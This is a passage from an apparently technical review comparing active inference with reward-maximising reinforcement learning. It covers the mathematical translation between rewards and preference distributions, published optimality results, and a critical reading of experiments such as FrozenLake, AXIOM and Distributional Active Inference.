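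The constant usually makes no difference because it changes the scores of all plans of the same length equally, but it matters if the agent can end the task early. A lizard that gets a reward of 1 for each minute in range has a reason to continue. Under the matching log preference, each minute scores −0.13, so the lizard would do better to stop. A modeller who translates the rewards of such a task has to put the constant back.

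### Matching and maximising

Under this translation, pragmatic value equals β times the expected reward, minus the constant. An agent that scored its policies by pragmatic value alone would be an ordinary reward maximiser. Expected free energy adds another term. If the agent can observe the states directly, there is no ambiguity, and G is just the risk:

G(π) = −βE[R] − H[q(s|π)] + constant

The entropy, H, is higher when the policy could lead to many different states. An active inference agent therefore gives up some expected reward for a wider range of predicted states.

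Suppose an agent prefers outcome A with probability 0.7 and outcome B with probability 0.3. Policy 1 always leads to A. Policy 2 leads to A 70 per cent of the time and to B otherwise.

| | Policy 1 | Policy 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected log preference | −0.357 | −0.611 |
| Entropy of the forecast | 0 | 0.611 |
| Risk | 0.357 | 0 |

A reward maximiser chooses policy 1, because A is worth more than B and policy 1 always produces A. An agent that minimises risk chooses policy 2, because its predicted outcomes match the preference distribution exactly.

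If the modeller keeps the same rewards and raises β, the preference for A becomes stronger and the choice eventually changes.

| β | Preferred probability of A | Risk, policy 1 | Risk, policy 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.357 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.169 | 0.066 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.076 | 0.228 |
| 10 | 0.9998 | 0.0002 | 1.931 |

The two policies tie at a β of about 2.4. This figure depends on which policies are available. A third policy that led to A 99 per cent of the time would have a lower risk than policy 1 until β reached about 6.6. No finite β guarantees that the agent will choose as a reward maximiser would in every case.

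The example also assumes that A and B are states of the world. Suppose instead that policy 2 takes the agent to a known place where a noisy process produces A or B. The randomness then counts as ambiguity, which adds 0.611 to policy 2's score, so the agent chooses policy 1, which scores 0.357. Gottwald and Braun (2020), in *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution*, say that in the usual form of active inference, the agent should match the desired distribution as long as the ambiguity is small. They ask whether it is wise to express preferences as a distribution to be matched. The modeller's choice of hidden states can decide whether the agent gambles. Playing a slot machine has an attraction beyond the money only if the modeller treats the result as a state rather than as noise.

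### When active inference maximises reward

Raising β makes the entropy term less important relative to reward. Da Costa and colleagues prove what happens as β grows without limit. Their standard is *Bellman optimality*: a rule for choosing actions is Bellman optimal if no other rule has a higher expected sum of future rewards, whatever the current state and time. They make four assumptions:

- There are finitely many states, actions and time steps.
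- The agent knows the transition probabilities and the rewards.
- Its preferences are the softmax of β times the rewards, and β tends to infinity.
- If the states are hidden, the agent's beliefs about them are exact posteriors.

Under these conditions, the standard scheme, which scores fixed sequences of actions, is Bellman optimal when the agent plans one step ahead. Sophisticated inference is Bellman optimal over any finite number of steps. If several actions offer the same reward, it picks those that lead to the most varied future states, which Da Costa and colleagues describe as keeping the agent's options open.

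The proof compares plans at finite values of β and then lets β grow. Setting β to infinity from the start would put all the preferred probability on the best states, so any plan that might miss them would have infinite risk. A plan with a 90 per cent chance of reaching them would then tie with one that had a 10 per cent chance.

The standard scheme can fail over two steps. Suppose an agent can go left for a certain reward of 0.6, or right, into a red room or a blue room with equal probability. In either room it must press a red or a blue button, and it gets 1 if the button matches the room and 0 otherwise. The agent can see which room it is in, so going right is worth 1. But the fixed sequences "right, then press red" and "right, then press blue" are worth only 0.5 each, so an agent using the standard scheme goes left once β is large enough for reward to dominate.

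Sophisticated inference first finds which button to press in each room, then uses those results to find that going right is better. As β grows, it becomes *backward induction*, which solves the last decision first and works back to the present. Without chance or hidden states, a fixed sequence of actions can do as well as a plan that adapts to what happens, so the standard scheme also finds the best first move in the limit of large β.

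Torresan and colleagues cite this work as showing that minimising expected free energy implies maximising reward when the agent uses sophisticated inference. That is true only in the limit, where the entropy of future states only breaks ties. With β = 1, the agent choosing between A and B fails to maximise reward even though it plans only one step. The theorem shows that a modeller can make an active inference agent behave like a reward maximiser, but doing so removes most of what distinguishes the two.

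### Reward as the probability of success

Reinforcement learning researchers have their own way of expressing reward as a probability. In *control as inference*, which an earlier section described as explaining an observed success, the model contains an extra yes-or-no variable for whether the agent acted optimally at each step. Reward determines the probability of "yes":

p(success|s, a) = exp(r(s, a))

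A probability can't be more than 1, so the rewards must be zero or negative. The modeller can arrange this by subtracting the largest reward from all of them. If the lizard's rewards are 0 in range and −2 when overheated, the probability of success is 1 in the first state and 0.14 in the second. Each of these probabilities is conditional on a different state, so they don't have to add up to 1, unlike the corresponding preferences, 0.88 and 0.12. The ratio between the two states is about 7.4 in both cases.

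In *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference*, Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020) identify where value is encoded as the main difference between the two approaches. Control as inference puts value in a likelihood, the probability of success given what happens, while active inference puts it in a prior over observations. Other differences are matters of convention. Control as inference usually produces a rule from states to actions for a fully observed world, and active inference usually produces fixed sequences of actions for a partly hidden one, but *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) explains how to reformulate either approach in the other's style. *Active Inference or Control as Inference* (2020) derives an equivalent of active inference from optimal control with hidden states.

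Where value enters the model affects how the agent explores. If the agent's forecasts follow the model's dynamics, which prevents the optimistic inference described earlier, and all actions are equally likely beforehand, control as inference maximises expected reward plus the entropy of its *actions*. If ten buttons all deliver food, the agent has a reason to vary which one it presses. Minimising risk gives it no such reason, because the result is always food. Millidge and colleagues conclude that control as inference supports only random exploration, whereas active inference directs the agent towards informative observations.

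For fixed sequences of actions, the comparison is simpler still. With the same rewards and with preferences over states, the two scores are

control as inference: −E[r] + ambiguity

active inference: −E[r] − H[q(s|π)] + ambiguity + constant

Apart from the constant, they differ only in the entropy of the predicted states. Millidge and colleagues treat ambiguity as another difference, present in control as inference and missing from active inference. But ambiguity is missing only if one writes expected free energy in terms of information gain and pragmatic value, since it is an explicit term in the equivalent form, risk plus ambiguity.

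They also argue that the two approaches differ philosophically, because control as inference keeps an accurate model of the world separate from the agent's goals, while active inference uses a biased model that predicts that the agent will get what it prefers. This overstates the difference for the discrete agents, whose preferences don't affect their forecasts.

Engineers were already using the matching form of the objective in *KL control*, which chooses actions to minimize the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the predicted states from a target distribution. Millidge and colleagues point out that active inference in a fully observed world is equivalent to this method. They say it is also equivalent to *state-marginal matching*, a reinforcement learning technique in which an agent learns to visit states as often as a target distribution specifies.

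At the other extreme, some versions of active inference are control as inference. Gottwald and Braun show this for a 2018 version, and the same is true of how *Spike-based Belief Propagation in Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) sets up its controller. That paper multiplies an ordinary model by a preference factor for each future observation, then infers the actions. One could relabel each factor as a probability of success, and its logarithm as a reward, without changing the inferred actions, although the paper notes that its approach needs no explicit reward function.

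### What information is worth in reward

The example of the rat that planned two steps ahead showed that a reward maximiser can also have a reason to gather information. Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, therefore takes expected free energy as given and asks how much reward an agent loses by choosing actions that minimise it. Wei compares this agent with the *Bayes-optimal* agent, which plans how its beliefs will change with each possible observation and maximises expected reward.

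Wei treats each planning method as a decision process whose states are the agent's own beliefs. In the standard form of active inference, where the agent scores each step and adds up the results, this process differs from the Bayes-optimal one in two ways. The planned beliefs are open-loop, meaning the agent carries its forecast forward without considering what it might learn from future observations. The reward also has an extra term for information gain. The preferences don't add a third difference, because Wei sets them equal to the exponential of the reward.

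To isolate the effect of information gain, Wei introduces a naive agent that plans open-loop and has no bonus for information. The *value of information* is the difference in expected reward between the Bayes-optimal agent and this naive one. Wei proves a bound on how much reward active inference loses relative to the Bayes-optimal agent, and concludes that information gain helps to reduce this loss by acting as a proxy for the value of information.

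The two-step maze shows how well this can work. The rat can read a cue before choosing an arm but can't leave the arm once it has entered. The table gives each agent's expected reward, using the preferences for food, nothing and a shock as rewards.

| | Rewards 2, 0, −2 | Rewards 3, 0, −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal agent | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Naive agent that enters an arm | 0 | 2 |
| Active inference, fixed sequences | 1.6 | 2 |

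With the first set of rewards, the information bonus leads the active inference agent to visit the cue, and the gap disappears. With the second set, the bonus is too small to have this effect, so the agent does no better than the naive one.

The bonus is therefore a rough substitute for the value of information. It also does not scale with the rewards. Multiplying the first set of rewards by 4 raises the value of reading the cue from 1.6 to 6.4 but leaves the bonus at 0.693 nats.

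Wei identifies a related side effect. For an ordinary reward maximiser, more certain beliefs are generally more valuable because the agent can act on them. The information bonus, however, shrinks as the agent becomes more certain. A perfect cue is worth 0.693 nats to a rat that is evenly divided between the arms, 0.325 to one that is 90 per cent sure, and nothing to one that already knows. An uncertain agent therefore has more bonuses left to collect, and Wei warns that collecting information may distract it from the task.

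### A score that no fixed reward reproduces

Milosevic, Hinrichs and Scherf (2026), in *Active Inference as a Convex Markov Decision Process*, describe the difference from reward in the most general terms so far. They use "policy" in the reinforcement learning sense, meaning a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. They assume that the agent plans over a finite number of steps and that its model stays fixed while it plans. They describe each policy by the probability, under that policy, of each combination of state and action occurring at each step.

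Expected reward is linear in these probabilities because it is the sum of each probability times a fixed number. Expected free energy also has a linear part, which covers preferences and ambiguity, but it subtracts the entropy of the predicted states. This makes it a *convex*, or bowl-shaped, function of the probabilities. A decision problem with a convex objective is called a *convex Markov decision process*.

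Suppose one action always gives A, another always gives B, and the agent chooses the first with probability x. With any fixed rewards, its expected reward is

xR(A) + (1 − x)R(B)

This is a straight line, so the best x is 0 or 1, unless the rewards are equal and every x is equally good. With preferences of 0.7 and 0.3, risk is instead

x ln(x/0.7) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/0.3)

If the agent chooses A with probability x and its preference distribution gives A 0.7 and B 0.3, the KL divergence of its choices from its preferences is 0.087 nats at x = 0.5, zero at 0.7, 0.116 at 0.9 and 0.357 at 1. The agent's single best policy is therefore to choose A 70 per cent of the time. No fixed rewards for A and B could make this mixture better than all the others.

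Milosevic and colleagues recover something like a reward by letting it depend on the agent's current policy. The reward for each state is, up to a constant, the log preference minus the log of how often the policy visits that state. Suppose the preference distribution gives A a probability of 0.7 and B 0.3. If the agent chooses A 90 per cent of the time, A is worth ln(0.7/0.9), or −0.25, and B is worth ln(0.3/0.1), or 1.10, so the agent should choose B more often. If it chooses A 70 per cent of the time, both are worth zero and it has no reason to change.

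This gives an algorithm in which the agent computes the rewards for its current policy, improves the policy with a standard reinforcement learning method, and repeats. They prove that the difference from the best achievable score shrinks at least in inverse proportion to the number of rounds. On a 5 by 5 grid, the resulting policy spread its planned visits widely, while a reinforcement learner given the same preferences as rewards kept to a direct route to the goal.

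Their result doesn't cover every version of active inference. Sophisticated inference, as Da Costa and colleagues define it for a fully observed world, scores each action by the divergence of the next state from the preferences, *given the current state*:

R(s, a) = −D_KL[p(s′|s, a)‖p_C(s′)]

This number depends only on the state and the action, so it is an ordinary reward function, although it changes whenever the transition probabilities do. Sophisticated inference always picks the action that gives A over the one that gives B, while Milosevic and colleagues' agent mixes the two actions. The same preference distribution therefore produces different behaviour under two published versions of the objective.

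Wei, too, expresses active inference with a fixed reward, but the reward depends on the agent's beliefs instead of the state of the world. Whether active inference "has a reward function" therefore depends partly on what a reward may depend on. In all of these versions, the preferences could have started as ordinary rewards for outcomes. The versions differ in the rule for combining those preferences with the agent's forecasts.

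### Who designs the goal?

de Vries counts it as an advantage for engineers that active inference avoids "a separate reward-design layer". He points out how hard it is to specify a reward function that produces the right behaviour in every condition a robot might meet. In active inference, he argues, nobody has to design a new cost function for each problem, because the agent always minimises free energy, and its preferences are part of a model whose parameters it can learn.

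But reinforcement learning has a fixed objective too, because the agent always maximises the expected sum of rewards. The reward function changes from task to task, as does the preference distribution. Later in the same paper, de Vries writes that the practitioner specifies the preference model. He hopes that engineers will eventually need to state only high-level preferences, such as the end result a cleaning robot should achieve, and that the robot will learn the rest of its model. An engineer can do the same in reinforcement learning by rewarding the agent only for a clean floor and letting it learn everything else.

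Specifying the goal is the difficult part of the design in both cases. If the robot prefers to see clean floors, it can satisfy the preference by pointing its camera at a clean patch, and a robot rewarded for seeing clean floors could do the same. Either designer could instead define the goal over the actual state of the floor, with the trade-offs described earlier.

De Vries also argues that a standard reinforcement learner can't resolve its uncertainty about whether its reward function is correct, because the reward lies outside the inference process. A preference distribution is part of the agent's model, so the agent could in principle be uncertain about it and update it. The agent would still need evidence of what its designer wants, such as an expert's demonstrations, and a reinforcement learner can infer rewards from those too.

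Torresan and colleagues see specifying preferences as a form of reward design, and they conclude that the two fields have more in common than researchers often claim. They think the name of the learning signal may matter less than how the agent uses it. Their view fits the exponential translation better than de Vries's does, because anyone who can write down suitable preferences can also write down the corresponding rewards.

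Designing preferences can still be a different task from designing rewards, because the agent may match the preferred frequencies. Suppose a security company wants a robot to guard the north gate on 70 per cent of nights and the south gate on the others, in an order that burglars can't predict. With a score of the kind that Milosevic and colleagues analyse, the designer can write down 0.7 and 0.3. Fixed rewards for the two gates can't single out this mixture. However, if the designer chooses 0.7 and 0.3 only to indicate that the north gate is more important, the robot may leave that gate unguarded on 30 per cent of nights.

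## What do experiments comparing the two approaches show?

In principle, a preference distribution can produce behaviour that fixed rewards can't single out as optimal, such as dividing a robot's nights between two gates. Active inference agents reportedly did better than reinforcement learners in several experiments, but the agents usually differed in more than the form of their goals. An active inference agent typically has a preference distribution, a bonus for information and a model of its world. A reward maximiser can also have the bonus and the model, so a higher score is evidence for preference distributions only if the baseline had both.

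### A lake where the frisbee moves

Sajid, Ball and colleagues compared their FrozenLake agent with two kinds of reinforcement learner. *Q-learning* uses no model. It keeps a running estimate of the long-run reward for each move from each square and explores by sometimes moving at random. The Bayesian reinforcement learner had a model, with counts of where its moves led and where it found rewards. It explored by *Thompson sampling*, drawing possible versions of the world from its beliefs and planning for those.

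The researchers ran each agent 200 times, for 500 episodes per run. In one version of the lake the frisbee and the hole stayed in place, and in the other they swapped places five times. Reaching the frisbee scored 100 and anything else scored 0.

| Average score | Frisbee stays | Frisbee moves |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, 10 per cent random moves | 97.8 | 66.1 |
| Q-learning, random moves phased out | 80.4 | 65.1 |
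| Bayesian reinforcement learning | 99.8 | 64.4 |
| Active inference | 99.9 | 98.9 |
| Active inference without preferences | 50.0 | 50.2 |

The active inference agent had a large advantage only when the frisbee moved. It recovered one episode after the first swap, while the reinforcement learners took about 40. Its model already contained the two possible arrangements as separate contexts, so it could infer the frisbee's location from a single fall into the hole. The Bayesian learner had no such contexts and needed enough new observations to outweigh its old counts. In a simple version of such counting, an agent starts with a count of 1 each for reward and no reward. After finding 20 rewards on a square, it estimates the chance of reward there at 95 per cent. It then needs 20 visits without reward to lower the estimate to 50 per cent.

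The world model explains this result, so the experiment should also have included a Bayesian learner with the same two contexts. Sajid and colleagues acknowledge that such a learner might behave much like their agent. They also didn't test an agent with preferences but no information gain, though they cite an earlier study by Cullen and colleagues that did. In that study, which used the video game Doom, the agent with information gain performed better.

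In another experiment on the lake, the researchers varied the goal by translating several reward functions into preferences. They ran 100 agents of each kind for 100 episodes. With a reward of 100 for the frisbee and −100 for the hole, the Bayesian learner scored 99.8 and the active inference agent 99.5, so expressing the goal as a preference made almost no difference.

With no rewards or preferences at all, Q-learning scored 0, the Bayesian learner 39.9 and active inference 44.0. Sajid and colleagues take the last two scores as a sign that these agents explore to improve their models. But an agent that picked every move at random on this lake would reach the frisbee in about 39 per cent of episodes, and its episodes would last 9.2 moves on average. The Bayesian learner's lasted 9.2 and the active inference agent's 8.7. So the Bayesian learner's results look like random movement, and the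 active inference agent's are only slightly different. (Q-learning scored 0 partly because the researchers switched off its random moves for this test.)

Better evidence of curiosity comes from a version in which the active inference agent had to learn what it would observe on each square. On its first trip, the agent visited new squares without returning to any. Sajid and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning gives an agent no motive to do this, since no reward depends on it. That is true of an agent that only maximises reward, but they didn't test one that also gets a bonus for gaining information.

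### Curiosity when rewards are rare

*Reinforcement Learning Through Active Inference* (Tschantz, Millidge and colleagues, 2020) did separate the information term from the rest of the agent. The agent minimised the free energy of the expected future, the alternative to expected free energy described earlier. It could see the true state of its environment, so it only had to learn how the environment worked.

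The agent learned this with a group of neural networks, each of which predicted the next state. It expected to gain information wherever their predictions differed. Suppose one network gives a move a 100% chance of leading left and another gives it a 100% chance of leading right. Observing the result would show which network is correct, so the expected gain is 0.693 nats of information. If both networks give left and right equal probability, their predictions are the same and the expected gain is zero, even though the result is random.

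The agent's goal was a bell curve over rewards, centred on the highest reward available, with a variance of 1. As with a temperature set point, doubling the shortfall from that reward makes it four times as bad, rather than twice as bad as it would be for a reward maximiser.

Two tasks gave a reward only for reaching the goal. One was the mountain car, this time without the specially built training environment of the 2009 simulation. The other was Cup Catch, in which the agent moves a cup to catch a ball attached to it. The researchers compared three agents, with five runs each:

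- the full agent
- an agent that ignored information and pursued only its preferences
- an agent that pursued its preferences and also sought transitions with highly variable predicted results

On the mountain car, the full agent performed optimally after one episode, while the other two on average did not explore well enough to do this. The agent without the information term stayed within the region that random actions can reach. In Cup Catch, all three learned at about the same rate and levelled off after around 20 episodes. Tschantz and colleagues suggest that random actions are enough to find that goal, so directed exploration adds little.

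In both comparisons, the agents had the same goal but explored differently, so the results show that information gain can help when an agent is unlikely to find a reward by chance. They don't test the effect of using a preference distribution, because the agent without the information term had the same bell curve as its goal. Testing that would require an agent with the same networks and information bonus that maximised ordinary reward.

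Their other comparisons are harder to interpret. In Half Cheetah, where a simulated two-legged runner gets frequent rewards for running or flipping, their agent did much better than *soft actor-critic* after 100 episodes. Soft actor-critic is a reinforcement learning method that encourages varied actions but has no world model, so the agents differed in their models, exploration and goals. Tschantz and colleagues note that these tasks don't require directed exploration, which makes the world model the most likely cause. In a maze without rewards, their agent covered more ground than one that moved at random, but they didn't compare it with any other curious agent.

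### Ten games in 10,000 steps

*AXIOM* (Heins and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent active inference agent that learns video games from their pixels, starting with some general assumptions about objects. The agent divides each image into objects, sorts them into types, and describes their movement with a shared set of simple patterns, such as falling or bouncing. It also learns how objects affect one another and which events bring rewards. It adds a pattern when the existing ones can't explain something new, and every 500 frames it tries to merge redundant patterns.

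The researchers designed ten simple games and ran each agent ten times on each game, for 10,000 steps per run. They compared AXIOM with two reinforcement learning baselines. BBF learns without a world model, and DreamerV3 learns one with a large neural network. All the agents received the game's rewards, so AXIOM didn't start with a more detailed goal than the others. The researchers also tested AXIOM without its information term. The table shows the average total reward.

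| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 | AXIOM without information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −90 | −114 | −71 |
| Bounce | 27 | −1 | 14 | 8 |
| Cross | −68 | −48 | −27 | −7 |
| Drive | −49 | −37 | −45 | −32 |
| Explode | 180 | 101 | 35 | 190 |
| Fruits | 182 | 86 | 60 | 200 |
| Gold | 190 | −26 | −21 | 207 |
| Hunt | 206 | 4 | 6 | 216 |
| Impact | 189 | 122 | 168 | 181 |
| Jump | −55 | −96 | −55 | −43 |

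Heins and colleagues' table shows that AXIOM beat both baselines in six games, tied with the better one in two, and scored below both in Cross and Drive. These results contradict their statement that AXIOM equals or beats both baselines in every game.

Removing the information term raised the average score in eight of the ten games. Some of these gains are smaller than the variation between runs, but in Drive the score rose from −49 to −32, with a standard deviation of 4 or less in both cases. Without the term, AXIOM beat both baselines in nine games. Heins and colleagues explain that the term leads the agent into informative situations where it loses points. The term did help in Bounce, as it had in Nuijten and colleagues' mazes. In those mazes the agent had to look to find out where the goal was, whereas in these games it may learn most of what it needs by trying to score points.

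The version without information gain chooses plans only by their expected reward, which makes it close to an ordinary reward maximiser with AXIOM's world model. Its success suggests that the advantage over the baselines comes mainly from that model. Another test supports this, since the agent's score fell from 190 to 45 in Gold and from 206 to 48 in Hunt when the researchers stopped it from merging redundant patterns.

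DreamerV3 also has a world model, so having one doesn't by itself explain AXIOM's advantage. AXIOM's model starts with assumptions that suit these games, in which a few single-coloured objects move along smooth paths and occasionally collide. The baselines have to learn these regularities from scratch, and they improved when the researchers let them play for longer. Heins and colleagues list the hand-engineered assumptions as a limitation. Testing AXIOM against a baseline that reinforcement learning researchers had built with the same assumptions about objects would show how much of the remaining gap depends on active inference.

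### An agent that learns the spread of its rewards

Akgül, Baykal and colleagues (2026), in *Distributional Active Inference*, write that active inference has so far brought no major practical gains over the best reinforcement learning, and that most attempts have rediscovered familiar exploration bonuses. They try to do better by combining active inference with *distributional reinforcement learning*, which estimates how likely each possible total reward is after an action, rather than only the average total as ordinary reinforcement learning does.

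They first derive their own version of the active inference objective. It has terms for predicting observations, for the expected log preference and for the entropy of the agent's actions, but no separate term for information gain. They note that the preference and entropy terms together amount to a standard form of reinforcement learning that rewards varied actions. They then use the usual exponential to convert the total reward of a course of events into a preference, so the agent seeks the highest expected reward, as a reinforcement learner does.

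The finished algorithm, DAIF, adds to distributional reinforcement learning a learned estimate of how uncertain its predictions of total reward are. It doesn't learn to predict the next state. To isolate the effect of the uncertainty estimate, the researchers built a baseline called DTD3, the same algorithm without the active inference part. They also compared DAIF with DSAC, another distributional method, and DRND, a method designed for exploration.

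They used 19 control tasks: seven with soft robots, seven with simulated bodies such as a dog or a humanoid, and five in which the agent saw only pixels. They ran each pixel task five times and every other task ten times, then ranked the agents by final reward, with 1 as the best rank.

| Average rank | DAIF | DTD3 | DSAC | DRND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft robots | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.7 |
| Simulated bodies | 1.5 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 3.1 |
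| Pixel tasks | 2.0 | 3.8 | 2.8 | 4.4 |

(The pixel rankings also include a fifth method, DrQ-v2, with an average rank of 3.0.)

DAIF had a higher average final reward than DTD3 in 17 of the 19 tasks. Some differences were tiny, but when the simulated dog had to run, DAIF scored 382 and DTD3 scored 260. DAIF took about 12 per cent more computing time. This is the best-controlled comparison with reinforcement learning among these experiments, because DTD3 had the same goal as DAIF and nearly the same learning method.

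For the same reason, this comparison is not evidence for preference distributions. The agents all maximised expected reward, and DAIF had neither an explicit information bonus nor a model for predicting states. Akgül and colleagues say that curiosity appears only implicitly, through the agent's uncertainty about the spread of its rewards, which they think makes its behaviour more exploratory. A simpler explanation is that DAIF may learn faster just because noise disrupts its learning less. It averages over this uncertainty during learning, which gives less weight to errors where it predicts noisy targets, and then chooses actions by their average predicted reward. Testing an agent that used the uncertainty only to weight its errors, with the same exploration as DTD3, would help to separate the two explanations.

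The researchers also tested DAIF on a grid where the agent observed two coordinates but only one combination of them affected what happened. As the grid grew, both a distributional learner and a model-based one failed to reach the goal reliably, while DAIF continued to succeed. On a simpler version with nothing to compress, DAIF did no better than the distributional learner. The advantage came from grouping states that behave alike, and a reward maximiser could use the same grouping.

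### Varying only the goal

Most of these experiments compare agents that have different models or methods of exploration. Their goals are either the same or only one of several differences between them. The FrozenLake experiment with translated rewards comes closest to isolating the effect of the goal, and it showed almost no difference. But one outcome on that lake was clearly best, so an agent that matches a distribution and an agent that maximises reward would both go for the frisbee.

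A fair test needs a task where matching and maximising lead to different choices. The designer would give two agents the same world model, planner and information bonus, then ask one to match a preference distribution and the other to maximise the corresponding reward. The result would still depend on how the designer scored the agents. Scoring by total reward favours the maximiser by definition, while scoring by how closely an agent's visits follow a target distribution favours the matching agent. The experiment could show which agent learns faster or copes better with errors in its model, but it could not show which goal an agent should have.

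Torresan and colleagues' grid world did vary only the preference distribution, but it included no reinforcement learner.

### Do people minimise surprise?

The simulated rat that explored a risky arm until it knew the odds shows what the theory predicts, but not what people do. By studying people, researchers can test which goal best describes choices that nobody programmed.

In *Evidence for surprise minimization over value maximization in choice behavior*, Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2015) tested the prediction that an agent that matches its outcomes to its preferences should seek a wide range of outcomes as well as valuable ones. They gave people a series of choices between two options. A model based on surprise minimisation explained the participants' choices better than one based on utility maximisation.

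A drinks machine illustrates the prediction. One button always gives tea, and the other gives tea or coffee with equal probability. Someone who likes both drinks equally and only maximises utility has no reason to prefer either button. For someone who minimises the divergence from their preferences, the second button is better by 0.693 nats, so at a precision of 1 they press it 67 per cent of the time. If tea is worth 0.5 nats more than coffee to them, they still press it 61 per cent of the time. They favour the first button only when tea is worth at least 1.4 nats more. (As with the slot machine in the last section, this holds only if the modeller treats the result as a state and not as noise.)

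Random errors can't explain a consistent preference for the second button, because someone who is indifferent and makes mistakes should press both equally often. In everyday life, though, a person may prefer it because they enjoy variety, or because they want coffee more after several cups of tea. Schwartenbeck and colleagues describe the predicted behaviour as keeping one's options open, which a utility maximiser can also have reason to do. A traveller who isn't sure what she will want for dinner may sensibly book a hotel near several restaurants. The second button differs because the machine, not the person, chooses the drink. An experiment therefore has to ensure that a wider range of outcomes has no practical use to the participant.

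Even a clear preference for variety would not show that people represent their goals as probability distributions. In the fully observed case, active inference scores an option by its expected reward plus the entropy of its outcomes. *Cooperation and Social Rules Emerging From the Principle of Surprise Minimization*, which cites the 2015 result in support, accordingly calls surprise minimisation an extension of utility maximisation. In a choice between two options, the model then predicts

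log odds = a × (difference in expected reward) + b × (difference in entropy)

In active inference, b is the precision γ and a is γβ. A reward maximiser with a bonus for variety follows the same equation, with b as the weight of the bonus. A researcher who fits a and b to a person's choices will get exactly the same predictions from the two models, however many choices the person makes.

Choices could still count against active inference. A negative b would mean that people avoid variety, which no positive precision can produce. But if b is positive, as the 2015 result suggests, the researcher needs evidence other than choices to decide between a preference distribution and a reward with a bonus.

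## Can active inference serve as a general theory of agents with goals?

Some proponents defend active inference as a general account of what an agent with goals is, rather than on its experimental results. Da Costa, Tenka and colleagues (2024) make the most ambitious case in *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, arguing from physics that all behaviour of large living things minimises risk and ambiguity.

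### An argument from physics

They divide the world into external states, s, the agent's observations, o, and the things the agent controls, a, such as its muscles. They then make three assumptions:

- The agent and its environment change together at random, so that each possible path through time has a probability.
- The agent is "precise", meaning that a detailed enough path of the external world determines everything the agent observes and does. They justify this by noting that people are large enough to obey classical mechanics.
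- The possible paths can be counted.

The derivation starts from the probability that an agent with history h takes a particular course of action. By the ordinary rules of probability,

−ln P(a|h) = E[ln P(o|s,a,h) + ln P(s|a,h) − ln P(a|s,o,h) − ln P(s,o|h)]

where the average is over whatever may follow the action. For a precise agent, the external path settles both the observations and the actions. The first and third probabilities are therefore 1, and their logarithms are zero. This leaves

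−ln P(a|h) = E[ln P(s|a,h) − ln P(s,o|h)]

Da Costa and colleagues interpret P(s,o|h) as the agent's preferences. Under this interpretation, the right-hand side is an expected free energy, which equals risk over external states plus ambiguity. The agent is more likely to take actions with lower expected free energy.

The algebra is correct, but "preferences" has an odd meaning here. P(s,o|h) is the probability of what will happen to the agent, averaged over the actions it is likely to take. Under these assumptions, the risk of an action is the negative logarithm of its probability, so no behaviour could violate the equation. Suppose a lizard moves into the shade 90 per cent of the time and otherwise stays in the sun. Its risk is −ln 0.9, or 0.11 nats, for moving and −ln 0.1, or 2.30 nats, for staying. If it stayed in the sun 90 per cent of the time instead, the two risks would swap and it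 would count as preferring the sun, even if it died of heat.

The second assumption also makes the ambiguity of every action zero, because the external path determines the observations. The derivation therefore gives the agent no reason to seek out clear observations. When Da Costa and colleagues simulate an agent, they use a coarser model and write the agent's preferences by hand, so their proof doesn't cover that agent's goals.

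They also call the framework universal because one can in theory rewrite any reinforcement learning algorithm that meets the assumptions as active inference. This may help researchers compare the assumptions behind different algorithms.

### Caution and utility

The simulation is supposed to show that active inference agents are sensibly cautious. One arm of a T-maze pays $1,000 per step and the other costs $1,000 per step. The agent has two steps and can leave an arm after entering it. If it guesses an arm and then goes to the good one, it ends with $2,000 or nothing. If it reads the cue first, it ends with $1,000 for certain. Da Costa and colleagues say their agent reads the cue because it avoids risk, whereas an agent that maximises reward plus information gain is indifferent between the cue and the arms.

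Their formula doesn't produce this difference. An even chance of 1,000 and −1,000 has the same average log preference as a certain zero. The predicted states are equally varied in both cases, and neither option is ambiguous, so the active inference agent also rates the cue and the arms equally.

Economists usually represent caution by letting each extra dollar add less utility than the last. Kuhn (2025), in *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis*, uses this approach to challenge the claim that active inference contains expected utility theory. If utility is the square root of the winnings in thousands of dollars, the gamble is worth 0.71 and reading the cue is worth 1, so an ordinary utility maximiser reads the cue.

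Kuhn also describes a paraglider choosing between two mountains. The first is 1 km high, and the climb succeeds with probability 0.6. The second is 1.5 km high, and the climb succeeds with probability 0.4. Failure means falling into a chasm. If the reward is height, both choices have an expected value of 0.6 and equally uncertain outcomes, so an active inference agent is indifferent. A cautious person would choose the first, as would an agent maximizing expected utility with a square-root utility function, which gives 0.60 for the first mountain and 0.49 for the second.

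A modeller could reproduce the paraglider's cautious choice by putting the square root of the height into C, but someone has to supply that preference. Kuhn doubts that such personal utilities are compatible with a theory that claims to derive agency from physics. The mathematics allows them, so the objection applies to the claim about where preferences come from, not to the discrete models.

### Goals built from the same concepts as beliefs

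The AI researcher Richard Ngo gave a different argument for active inference in March 2025. He observed that expected utility theory treats beliefs and goals as entirely separate, even though agents build both from the same concepts. Suppose a child wants to protect animals and then learns that corals are animals. This changes her beliefs about reefs and also makes her want to protect corals. Expected utility theory doesn't describe how such changes happen because it assumes the agent's beliefs and goals are already formed.

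Ngo thinks active inference does better because it describes how an agent builds its beliefs and goals over time. In the version he has in mind, the brain is a hierarchy in which each level predicts the one below. The agent's goals are predictions so rigid that, when they conflict with the senses, it is easier to change the world than to revise them. He adds that expected utility maximisation is a special case of active inference if one treats log probability as utility and ignores the value of information.

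The idea of rigid predictions fits the continuous models, and faces the objection that people can want what they don't expect. The point about shared concepts doesn't depend on that idea. In a discrete model, forecasts and preferences are separate distributions over the same list of states or observations. But a reward function over those states uses the same list too, and neither approach includes a rule for updating the goal when the list changes. If a lizard learns to divide "body in range" into "digesting" and "resting", a reward function can give both states the old reward, but a preference distribution has to divide the old probability between them, which requires choosing how much each state gets.

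### When goals compete

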